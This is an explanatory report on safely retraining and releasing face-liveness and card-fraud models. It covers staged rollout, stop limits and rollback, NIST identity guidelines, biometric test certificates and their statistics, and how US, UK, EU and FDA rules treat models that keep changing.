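**Checks by demographic group** use the same results, divided by age, gender and skin tone. Suppose the false rejection rate falls from 1% to 0.9% overall, but rises from 1% to 3% for a group that makes up 5% of users. Among 990,000 genuine users, total refusals fall from 9,900 to 8,910, while refusals in that group rise from 495 to 1,485. The overall rate still improves because the rate for everyone else falls to about 0.8%. The check adds little delay if the test set already contains enough people from each group. In 1,000 sessions from the affected group, the vendor would expect 10 refusals before the update and 30 after it. In 50 sessions, it would probably see at most two, which is too few to detect the increase.

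In **silent parallel running**, the new model scores live traffic beside the old one, but only the old model's decisions take effect. Customers are therefore unaffected if the new model is slow, crashes or misreads pictures from a newly released phone. Engineers can also count how often the models disagree before anyone knows the right answers. In the million-session example, the models would disagree in 9,000 + 14,000 = 23,000 sessions, and exactly one of them would be right in each. If reviewers could determine the right answer for a random 500 of these, they would expect to find the old model right in about 196, and could estimate the total number of negative flips to within about 1,000.

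In payments, many disagreements between the old and new models stay unsettled for weeks because fraud labels arrive late, and they are never settled if the old model blocked the payment. Four days of running the models in parallel therefore shows where they disagree much more reliably than it shows whether the new model is better. In the example, waiting 45 days for disputes would let through 9,000 fraudulent payments, which few banks would accept.

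In a **release to a small share**, the new model's decisions take effect for, say, 1% of customers. The vendor should assign each customer to one version permanently, because an attacker who gets a random version at each attempt can retry until they reach the weaker one. This step shows how people react to the new model, for example by retrying, giving up or calling for help.

A staged release is much better at revealing false rejections than false acceptances. Take the face check from the first section, with a million sessions a day, 1% of them attacks, an attack acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 1%. A 1% release covers 10,000 sessions a day, and the vendor would expect 194 refusals (95 attackers and 99 genuine users). If the new model doubled the false rejection rate, refusals would rise to 293. If it doubled the attack acceptance rate, they would fall only to 189, a change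 nobody would notice. The vendor's own testers therefore need to attack the new version during this step.

**Stop conditions** are limits that the vendor sets before release so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident. In this example, the vendor could halt the release if refusals exceed 240 in a day, which would almost certainly happen if the false rejection rate doubled but almost never by chance. CISA recommends written limits on error rates and suggests an automatic breaker that halts the release. A limit on refusals won't detect a model that accepts people it should refuse, so the vendor also needs a limit on how many of its testers' attacks succeed.

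**Rollback** restores the old version. On a server this can take minutes if the old model is still loaded, but the vendor has to rehearse it. If customers have already enrolled with the new face model, the old one may be unable to read their templates, so the system should create both kinds of template until the release is complete. Rollback also doesn't close accounts that were wrongly opened under the new model, so the vendor needs a record of which version made each decision to let staff recheck them. The fraud that prompted the update will also start to succeed again, so a bank should have a temporary blocking rule ready and test it on a small share of payments first.

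## What the US digital identity guidelines require and what a test certificate shows

A vendor that releases its models in careful steps gathers a lot of evidence about each new version, but its customers see little of it. Government guidelines can require the vendor to run certain tests and share the results. An independent laboratory can also test the product by attacking it and issue a certificate for the version it tested, but a different version may be running a year later.

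### Whom the guidelines bind

NIST published the current edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The base volume covers risk management, and Volume A covers identity proofing.

The guidelines bind US federal agencies, except in their national security systems. State, local and tribal governments and private companies may use them voluntarily. Banks and vendors that sell only to banks therefore don't have to follow them, but a vendor that serves a federal agency does if its contract requires it. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the base volume's central chapter, recommends that the officials who approve agency systems ask identity providers for evidence that they follow the chapter's risk-management process. The guidelines don't regulate card-fraud models, though they mention payment-fraud data as a source of clues about compromised accounts.

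Temoshok and colleagues use "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for recommendations. The table uses this distinction to sort the clauses that matter most for threat intelligence and updates.

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Monitor the threat landscape, regularly assess defences against the latest fraud tactics, and use available threat-intelligence feeds | Exchange security and fraud information with outside identity services |
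| Fraud checks | Monitor how well they perform | Use independent tests, such as red-team exercises |
| Face matching and attack detection | Have outside bodies test the algorithms periodically, and publish the results | Run internal tests on the algorithm provider's update schedule |
| Source of the video | Use technical controls, such as virtual-camera detection, to check that it comes from a real sensor | Authenticate the camera or the device |
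| Forged media | Analyse all media for signs of manipulation, and test the analysis on available forgeries | Look for signatures of known generative AI and deepfake tools |
| AI models | Tell customers about training methods, training data, the frequency of updates and all test results | Apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

Controls marked "shall" are required, but an organisation may replace one with a different control if it documents the reason, how the two compare and what risk remains.

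An agency that uses iProov's face check could cite the disclosure clause in the last row to demand figures the company hasn't published, such as how often it updates its models and how many genuine users a new version rejects in tests. The clause doesn't require the figures to be made public.

### The limits on errors

Volume A sets numerical limits for some errors. A provider that checks faces remotely must keep its impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%. IAPAR measures how often the whole system accepts impersonation attempts that use a given type of fake. APCER covers liveness detection alone, while IAPAR also depends on whether the fake matches the victim's photo.

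Suppose a liveness detector accepts 10% of masks, and the face matcher accepts 60% of those. The APCER is 10% but the IAPAR is 6%, which is within the limit. If the vendor installs a more tolerant matcher that accepts 90% instead of 60%, the IAPAR rises to 9% and exceeds the limit, although the liveness detector hasn't changed. A vendor that tests only the component it has just updated would miss this.

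For matching, the limits are one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. No demographic group's performance may be more than 25% worse than the whole population's. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of an overall false non-match rate of 0.6%, which allows at most 0.75% for any group. The update in the earlier example lowered false rejections to 0.9% overall but raised them to 3% for one group. If those rejections came from face matching, the limit for that group would be 0.9% × 1.25 = 1.125%, and the update would break the rule.

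Smaller breaches are hard to detect. To estimate a rate of 0.75% to within 0.15 percentage points at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 12,700 independent attempts from that group alone:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.0075 × 0.9925 / 0.0015² ≈ **12,700**

The guidelines set no limit on how much forged media a provider's image analysis may miss. The provider must test the analysis against available forgeries, record how many it misses, and show agencies the results on request. A provider whose analysis missed half of the forged videos could still comply with this clause. The 7% limit applies only to presentation attacks, not to injected video.

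### No clause orders retraining

An agency could follow all these clauses for years without retraining a model. The base volume requires a continuous evaluation and improvement programme, with a documented process for acting on its findings. The agency could act by adding a rule, tightening a threshold, adding a device check or changing vendor.

It makes sense not to require retraining. In the face liveness experiments, an update designed to catch a new attack did more harm than good unless that attack made up at least about 15% of traffic. Requiring vendors to retrain at fixed intervals would force some of them to release harmful updates.

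The guidelines are weaker on testing. They require outside bodies to test the algorithms "periodically", but Volume A gives no interval, and the guidelines recommend but do not require internal testing on the provider's update schedule. A provider could replace its liveness model every week and have a laboratory test one version every two years. It would still have to monitor how its fraud checks perform, but because fraud labels arrive late, that monitoring may not reveal a weak model for months.

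Providers must have a policy for telling agencies about changes to the service, and Volume A lists new biometric algorithms as an example. Whether a retrained version of the same algorithm counts is open to interpretation, so agencies would do well to settle that in the contract.

Providers also need to hear from any agency that later discovers an account was fraudulent. Volume A says only that agencies "should" set up a way to report the outcomes of fraud investigations, where the law allows. Providers, however, must give people a way to report that they have been impersonated.

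### What iProov says the guidelines require

NIST's digital identity guidelines require providers to analyse media for signs of modification, manipulation, tampering or forgery. They recommend, but do not require, analysing it for signatures of AI-generated content and deepfakes. In December 2025, iProov (2025) incorrectly wrote that organisations using remote identity proofing at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels "must" check for those signatures.

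The two kinds of analysis overlap, but a signature is a trace that a particular program leaves, so a detector can look for it only after somebody has studied that program. General analysis might detect that the light on a face doesn't match the room, whichever program made the video. Neither would catch an unaltered recording of a real person, so the required checks on the camera and device matter.

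iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* also says that SP 800-63-4 now refers to CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for testing defences against injection. Volume A's sections on biometrics and on injected and forged media don't name it. A provider can use a CEN/TS 18099 result as evidence that its defences work, but those sections don't require one.

### What each certificate covers

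ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection and reporting the results. The guidelines require providers to use it, but a laboratory still has to choose the attacks. *iProov PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2020), from the US laboratory iBeta, describes a test that used only simple, readily available methods. Volunteers supplied high-quality photos and videos of themselves, and testers had at most eight hours per person. The letter lists the versions of the app and the SDK (the code that customers build into their own apps) and the phone, an iPhone 11.

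CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks and has three levels: Basic, Substantial and High. *FaceTec 3D FaceScan Level 2 IAD (CEN High) evaluation* (2025), by Britain's Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, describes the laboratory's test of FaceTec, a competitor of iProov. For the High level, testers had to use at least three methods of injection and 15 types of fake content. The system fails if a single attack at or below that level succeeds. It must also refuse no more than 15% of genuine users in at least 300 attempts, which is a very loose limit.

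The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its passwordless sign-in standards, certifies face verification for identity checks. Its scheme covers face matching and presentation attacks but not injection. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), whose four editors include one from iProov, requires tests with 14 types of attack on 15 people. The system may accept at most 7% of attacks of any one type and 4% overall.

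iProov received a FIDO certificate in July 2024, with an IAPAR of 0.00%. FIDO Alliance (2024) lists a false accept rate of 0.021%, or about one in 4,800, for whole verification attempts, which may include several pictures. NIST's limit of one in 10,000 applies to single comparisons, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the certificate doesn't show that iProov meets that limit.

At the level iProov achieved, the laboratory only has to confirm that the false accept rate is below one in 100, and the vendor must declare that it is one in 10,000 or better. Under FIDO's certification policy, the laboratory isn't meant to analyse such declarations in depth (FIDO Alliance, 2024). FIDO's comparison of demographic groups is optional. A FIDO certificate is therefore useful evidence for an agency that follows the NIST guidelines, but not proof of compliance.

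ISO/IEC 25456 is meant to become the international standard for injection attacks. In February 2026, iProov (2026) described it as still under development. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that the European specification will be the starting document for an international standard.

| Standard or scheme | What it covers | Example | Version named | Dates |
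|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Presentation attacks | iBeta's letter for iProov | App 7.4.1 and SDK 7.5.0 on an iPhone 11 | Tested July 2020 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Injection attacks | Ingenium's letter for FaceTec | SDK 9.7.92 on a Samsung S23 | Tested November 2025, no expiry date |
| FIDO face verification | Presentation attacks and matching | iProov's certificate | None | Issued July 2024, expires January 2028 |

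A buyer can compare the versions listed in the two laboratory letters with the version it runs. But iProov's FIDO certificate gives only the product's name, "iProov Dynamic Liveness", even though FIDO's policy is to include a version on certificates.

### iProov's 40-day injection test

In February 2026, iProov (2026) announced that its product had passed CEN/TS 18099 at the High level and Ingenium's own, more demanding Level 4. Testers spent 40 days trying to inject video without finding a working method. The announcement doesn't include a software version or a device.

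This is good evidence that the product was hard to attack. But an injection test has two stages. Testers first look for a way to replace the camera's video, then use it to send in deepfakes and other fakes. Here the testers never found a way in, so they delivered none of the 15 or more types of fake content they had planned to use. The result therefore does not show how well iProov's picture checks would detect a deepfake if a later tool got past the device checks. FaceTec's test provides evidence about the second stage, because Ingenium delivered 15 types of fake content and none fooled the system.

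iProov presents blocking the route as a fundamentally different security posture from detecting malicious content after it has entered. Blocking it is certainly better, as long as it stays blocked. According to Biometric Update, Ingenium completed an evaluation of the product in September 2025, the month in which iProov announced that it had found a new tool for injecting video into iPhones. Neither company has said publicly whether the testers tried that tool.

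The reports also give different levels. Biometric Update described the September test as Ingenium's Level 2, equivalent to CEN High, whereas iProov later announced Level 4. There may have been two evaluations. The CEN level is the better basis for comparing vendors, because Level 4 belongs to a single laboratory's scale. iProov itself criticises testing frameworks that make vendors' results impossible to compare.

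iProov's 40 days may include work other than active testing. FaceTec's evaluation took 30 person-days, of which 20 were active testing and the other 10 went on planning, preparing fakes and writing the report. If Ingenium divided iProov's 40 days in the same proportion, about 27 were active testing.

During iProov's test, the system refused 1.3% of genuine users. If Ingenium used the minimum of 300 attempts, that is four refusals, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.4%. At those rates, a service with a million genuine users a day would refuse between about 4,000 and 34,000 of them.

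### What a test with no successful attacks can prove

A result of zero is more convincing after 1,000 attempts than after ten. If a system accepts a fraction *p* of a certain kind of attack, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest acceptance rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

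For *n* = 42, this gives 6.9%. A laboratory that sees no success in 42 independent attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below NIST's 7% limit, and 42 is the smallest number that allows this. If one attack succeeds, the laboratory needs 66 attempts in total for the same confidence. The clause that sets the limit doesn't specify a confidence level or a number of attempts. In a test of ten attacks, a system that accepts 15% of attacks has a 20% chance of stopping all ten.

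The table shows the formula applied to several real and hypothetical tests. FaceTec publishes attack counts in a summary of its laboratory tests, which makes its results easier to assess than if it published only a percentage.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Where the number comes from | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One attempt with each of the three injection methods that CEN High requires | 63% |
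| 15 | One attempt with one type of attack on each of FIDO's 15 people | 18.1% |
| 42 | The minimum for NIST's limit | 6.9% |
| 48 | Injection attacks on FaceTec in October 2025 | 6.1% |
| 210 | One attempt with each of FIDO's 14 attack types on each of 15 people | 1.4% |
| 2,100 | Presentation attacks on FaceTec in 2023 | 0.14% |

As the top row shows, this formula doesn't suit iProov's injection result. It assumes methods drawn at random, but the testers spent weeks adapting their three methods to the product, as skilled attackers would. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on their skill and effort, which a buyer can judge only from a detailed account of what they tried. The buyer can't convert the result into an acceptance rate.

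When a laboratory repeats attacks, the number of attempts with each kind matters more than the total. The 48 injection attacks in FaceTec's test used emulators, virtual cameras and tampering with the connection between programs, on Android, iPhones and the web. If the laboratory spread them evenly, it made about five attempts with each combination of method and platform. Even if all five attacks failed, the true acceptance rate for that combination could still be 45%.

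Attempts also aren't independent if the same mask, phone or volunteer appears in many of them. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of attempts:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a laboratory uses one type of mask ten times on each of 15 people. If ρ is 0.5, the 150 attempts give about as much information as 150 / 5.5 ≈ 27 independent attempts, and the highest rate not ruled out is 10.4% instead of 2%. The laboratory would have done better to test more people with fewer attempts each.

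These limits apply only to the attacks and system version tested. They don't predict how many live attacks will succeed, because attackers concentrate on whatever works and keep trying. If a system accepts 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker allowed ten attempts will get through about half the time. Reducing retries may therefore improve security more than another model update.

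### Which changes need a new test

Read strictly, a certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. In practice, certification schemes need a rule for deciding which later changes affect whether it still applies.

The FIDO Alliance sets rules for changes to certified biometric components built into authenticators, such as the fingerprint reader in a security key. For a small software change that doesn't affect matching, such as compiling the program for a new platform, the vendor must submit a written justification. A major software change that affects matching requires a laboratory retest, but the laboratory may reuse its original test data if the vendor never received them. If the sensor changes as well, the product needs a new certification. A vendor that skips the required process risks losing its certificate.

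Retesting on old data is quick and shows whether the new version still decides familiar cases correctly. The condition that the vendor hasn't seen the data is essential, because the vendor could otherwise train the model on it. But old recordings contain no new attacks, so the retest can't show whether an update meant to stop them works.

The table of changes in FIDO's policy also fits liveness detection poorly, because it sorts software changes mainly by their effect on matching. No row clearly describes a completely retrained liveness detector, which is a major change but may not affect matching. Face verification for identity checks has its own policy, which covers recertification, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation*. A buyer should ask the vendor how that policy treats a retrained liveness model.

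How long a certificate lasts matters less than these rules. FIDO's general policy gives face verification certificates three years, although iProov's runs for three and a half and cites an earlier version of the policy. If a vendor released a new model every month, a three-and-a-half-year certificate would remain valid through about 40 later versions. It would still prove that the company once built a system that passed, but it would be weak evidence about the model now in use.

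### Laboratory tests and live monitoring

Vendors that monitor attacks continuously can object that attackers may start using a new tool the week after a test ends, which the certificate won't reflect. When iProov passed Ingenium's evaluation, its chief executive, Andrew Bud, said that the company's monitoring centre gives customers protection "that goes far beyond traditional software". On this view, the test confirms that the defences were strong when tested, and the monitoring centre keeps them strong as attacks change.

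By this argument, the more often iProov's centre changes the model, the less the laboratory result applies to it. iProov advises buyers to ask which laboratory tested a capability, against which standard and at what level. They should also ask which version the laboratory tested and what has changed since, which iProov's announcement does not state.

There is also a strong case for laboratory testing. Like a vendor's red team, laboratory testers can count the attacks that a system accepts, and they have less reason than the vendor to want a good result, although the vendor usually pays them. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, told Biometric Update that independent evaluation matters throughout the life of an identity, and that weak checks at account opening create "a big back door for attackers" (Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV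 certification program*).

Laboratories also make their tests harder as attacks improve. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, a sponsored article, quotes iBeta's Evan Call, who says many people now treat Level 3 presentation attack tests "like it's the new Level 2". iBeta sells those tests, but buyers should want the trend he describes. Because of that trend, two products with certificates from different years may have been tested against quite different attacks.

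Testing every update in full would be impractical. At 30 person-days each, weekly evaluations would take 1,560 person-days a year, or about seven full-time testers for a single product. Customers would also remain exposed to the attack that prompted the update while the vendor waited for each result.

Monitoring can't simply replace testing, though. NIST's AI 800-4, published in March 2026, points to a lack of validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use, so the digital identity guidelines require agencies to monitor threats and performance without an established way to show that their monitoring works. None of the standards above measures how many new attacks the analysts at a monitoring centre notice. A laboratory could test this by sending unannounced attacks through a live service for several weeks, with the operator's permission, and recording how many the analysts found and how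 long they took.

A sensible compromise for updates is a full evaluation every year or two and a short independent retest after each major change. Testing each of FIDO's 14 types of attack 42 times would take 588 attempts, or 49 hours at five minutes per attempt. Two testers could finish in just over three working days, while the new model runs alongside the old one without affecting decisions.

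## How bank and European rules treat a model that keeps changing

Test certificates and the NIST guidelines cover face checks, while a bank's card-fraud model falls under banking and payment rules. Suppose a bank that handles 160,000 card payments a day wants to retrain its fraud model every week. The current version declines 320 payments a day, half of them genuine. The tests and records required before each release depend on where the bank operates.

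### United States: new guidance since April 2026

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, which is the harm that can come from decisions based on a model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

In SR 11-7, regulators told banks to validate material changes to their models and to review every model at least once a year. The new text contains neither instruction. How often a bank validates a model now depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. The regulators use "materiality" to describe the importance of a model, not the size of a change, so the bank has to decide for itself which weekly versions need full validation.

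Validation generally comes before a model's first use. In an urgent case, the bank may use the model before validating it if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds controls such as closer monitoring. A wave of fraud could easily count as urgent, but if a bank relied on this exception every week, the exception would replace its normal process.

Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. This is difficult when fraud labels arrive late. If a bank releases a new version every week and disputes take 45 days to arrive, it can't judge a version's full week of decisions until 52 days after release, by which time it has released seven newer versions. The bank can still learn whether its retraining procedure tends to produce good models, which is a reason to validate the procedure as well as individual versions.

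The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Simple deterministic rules fall outside the definition of a model, so a simple blocking rule written by an investigator isn't covered, but the retrained model is. A model bought from a vendor is covered too, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

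### United Kingdom: small changes that add up

British supervisors deal more directly with models that change themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. Since May 2024, the principles have applied to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the PRA still relies on these principles and extended them to stress-testing models in April 2026.

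SS1/23 defines a dynamic model as one that can adapt or recalibrate autonomously in response to new inputs. A fraud model that is refitted every week without human involvement meets this definition. The PRA expects banks to test material changes, including those that become material only over time. The test should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. Each bank sets its own criteria for what is material.

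Some respondents to the PRA's consultation objected that rerunning performance tests at every recalibration would take too much computing. In *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA responded by merging its separate clause on dynamic models into the general clause on model changes. It kept the concern that many small recalibrations could add up to an untested material change.

Small updates to the fraud model can add up to a material change within weeks. Suppose the bank treats a 10% rise in refusals of genuine payments as material, and each weekly version refuses 2% more of them than the last. No single update comes near that limit, but the fifth takes the total rise past 10% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104). After 26 updates, the bank refuses about 268 genuine payments a day instead of 160. To notice this in time, the bank would have to compare each new version with the last one it fully validated, not just with last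 week's.

In *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), slides for meetings with 21 firms, the PRA suggests that six months may be too long between checks on a dynamic model. A model updated weekly would change 26 times in that period. The slides also suggest approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch. These suggestions are the regulator's current thinking, not new rules, but a bank planning weekly updates would be unwise to ignore them.

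The two countries treat blocking rules differently. The PRA names financial-crime systems as an example of calculation systems that may be complex enough for parts of SS1/23 to apply, even if they are not strictly models. A British bank with several hundred interacting blocking rules might therefore have to manage them much as it manages its model.

### European payment rules: known fraud and proof of monitoring

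EU law already requires banks to monitor payments. The technical standards under the current payment services directive, PSD2, list "known fraud scenarios" among the factors banks must take into account. They also require banks to document their security measures and have them tested and audited periodically.

These standards tie one exemption directly to results. A bank may skip the customer's second authentication step for low-risk online card payments of up to €250 only while fraud stays at or below 0.06% of the value of its online card payments. If the rate is too high for two quarters in a row, the bank must stop using the exemption. A few bad weekly updates could therefore contribute to a bank losing the exemption, although the standards don't mention retraining.

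The Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this, but it isn't law yet. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's vote is provisionally set for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

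The Council of the European Union's April compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still requires banks to take known fraud scenarios into account. It sets no interval for updating a model, and a bank could account for a newly known scenario by adding a detection rule instead of updating its model.

Banks will also find it harder to claim ignorance, because they will have to join arrangements for sharing information about suspected fraud, and the European Commission will set up a platform to analyse fraud trends. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes the Regulation as part of a shift towards "intelligence-led fraud prevention" but cautions that sharing data is not a complete strategy.

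Several details matter for a model that changes every week:

- **Proof.** The payer's bank must monitor a payment before carrying it out, and the recipient's bank must do so before releasing the money. If the payer's bank can't show the payer that both did this, it must refund the payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The bank would be wise to record which version scored each payment. However, this clause requires proof of monitoring, not of accuracy, so a badly retrained model could still produce the right paperwork.
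- **Unusual payments.** An unusual payment order is not by itself an objectively justified reason to suspect fraud. A recipient's bank that wants to hold back money needs such a reason, so a high novelty score alone won't do.
- **Old examples.** A bank may keep fraud data received from other banks for at most five years after the suspected fraud. If it uses those cases to check that new versions still catch old frauds, it will eventually have to delete them.

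The refund rules may also change the labels. Customers tricked by someone posing as their own bank will get their money back if they promptly tell the bank and the police, which should give the bank early and fairly reliable labels. The Paypers notes that this right doesn't cover romance or investment scams, so their victims have less reason to report them.

The EU law most relevant to retraining may be the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way, and replacing a live fraud model very likely counts as such a change.

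### The EU AI Act: two exceptions

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Biometric identity verification and financial fraud detection are not normally on that list. The biometric entry covers remote identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The entry on creditworthiness and credit scores excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

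Both exceptions depend on what the system is for. If the bank also used its fraud score to decide who gets a loan, the fraud exception probably wouldn't cover it, because the score would be helping to assess creditworthiness. A face-check vendor that compares each selfie with a gallery of known fraudsters is no longer only confirming a claimed identity. It is less clear whether that makes the system high-risk, because the Act defines remote identification as working without the person's active involvement, and people take their own selfies.

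The roadside camera system described earlier, which saves new pictures of people after successful matches, is a much clearer case of remote identification. Its provider would have to meet the duties in Article 15. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. In the camera system, one wrong match could add a stranger's face to somebody's record and make another wrong match more likely. The provider must also take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act doesn't specify a technique or an acceptable error rate for either problem.

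The original 2024 text set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text for their deadline.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This applies to changes in the system's performance as well as to the system itself, so "we will retrain the model regularly" is unlikely to be enough. The provider would have to describe how performance may change and how the system will continue to comply.

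An unplanned change is substantial only if it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider facing a new attack could therefore release an emergency update without a new assessment, but it would need good evidence that the update did neither.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure for the same problem. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, but it generally has to apply again for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover.

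FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for changing AI software into three parts. The first describes the permitted changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether every device gets the same ones. The second sets out which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how users will receive that version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

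For example, a manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable detection rate. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to release a retrained version that fell below that rate. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

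Neither the US nor the UK banking guidance provides for a supervisor to approve a plan like this. A bank could still use one internally and have its independent validators review the procedure in depth once, then check the results each week.

### An illustrative plan for the weekly fraud model

The following plan is invented, and a real one would be much longer. "Validated version" means the last version that the bank's independent validators examined in full.

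| Part of the plan | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Refit the same type of model once a week on newer labelled payments, with the same inputs |
| Needs new approval | New inputs, a new type of model, a new source of labels, or any use other than stopping card fraud |
| Training data | Use frauds confirmed by phone at once; hold unconfirmed disputes for two weeks |
| Test on old frauds | Miss at most 1% of the frauds in a trusted test set that the validated version catches |
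| Test on genuine payments | Refuse at most 10% more genuine payments than the validated version. Both versions score last week's payments, and investigators phone a random sample of cardholders where they disagree |
| Test on a new attack | Hold back 30 confirmed cases from training and catch at least 15 of them |
| Release | Five days of silent parallel running, then two days on 10% of cards, then all cards |
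| Halt | Pause if the 10% group has more than 50 refusals in a day. Phone 20 of those cardholders and continue only if at least 10 of the payments were fraudulent |
| Fallback | Keep the validated version loaded, and let the duty manager restore it without further approval |
| Emergency | During a confirmed attack, skip the silent running but not the tests, and tell the validators the same day |
| Main risks | Forgetting old frauds, learning from poisoned labels, refusing more honest customers |
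| Expiry | Full validation after 26 updates, or before releasing any version that exceeds a limit |

The halt limit of 50 refusals a day is based on the size of the first release. Ten percent of cards produce about 16,000 payments a day, of which the current model would refuse 32. Refusals would exceed 50 by chance on roughly one day in a thousand. If a faulty version doubled them to 64, the bank would notice on the first day about 95% of the time. With only 1% of cards, the bank would expect about three refusals a day, too few to detect a doubling reliably in one day.

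### Can a plan cover an attack that nobody foresaw?

An obvious objection is that fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, so a bank that writes its plan in January can't name the fraud that will appear in June. The FDA can ask for specific changes because brain scans don't adapt in this way.

The plan for updating a model may be able to set the procedure and the limits without naming future attacks, because most of the limits protect things the bank already knows about, such as honest customers and the model's ability to detect old frauds. For example, the bank can decide in advance how many more genuine payments it is prepared to refuse in order to stop a new fraud.

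If a retrained version would catch all 200 daily payments in the earlier example of a new fraud, refusals in the 10% group will rise from 32 to about 52 a day. Catching the new fraud will therefore probably trigger the halt, so the plan includes the phone calls to check whether the extra refusals are frauds or mistakes. Of the 52 refused payments, 36 are fraudulent (16 old frauds and 20 new ones), so investigators should find about 14 frauds in 20 calls. If the extra 20 refusals were all mistakes, they should find about six. A plan that automatically withdrew any version with too many refusals would have blocked this update, even though the bank needed it to stop the new fraud.

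The calls also help if criminals try to stall an update by flooding the bank with obviously fraudulent payments. The flood would trigger the halt, but the calls would show that the refusals were correct. The flood would still use up 20 of the 100 checks that investigators can make in a day.

The reply is weakest on evidence that the update works. A test set built in January has no examples of June's fraud, so the plan has to rely on the 30 cases held back from training. If the new version catches 20 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. That range is narrow enough to reject a useless update but too wide to show how well a good one works. If the model scores the new fraud as safe and investigators haven't confirmed any cases, the bank can't run the test.

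The objection holds when the model can't detect the new fraud from its existing inputs. Suppose the only sign is remote-control software running on the customer's device. To use that sign, the bank would have to add an input, which the plan doesn't permit. In the EU, the bank would also have to check that the input falls within the categories of data the Payment Services Regulation allows for monitoring. If approval takes three weeks instead of the usual one-week release, and a temporary rule stops half of the 200 fraudulent payments attempted each day, 1,400 more get through during the extra two weeks.

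Allowing any new input in an emergency would avoid that delay, but the bank would be using untested data when its staff had the least time to check for mistakes. It would do better to have its validators examine a few promising inputs in advance and list them in the plan as permitted additions. The bank would have to guess which ones it might need, and would sometimes guess wrong.
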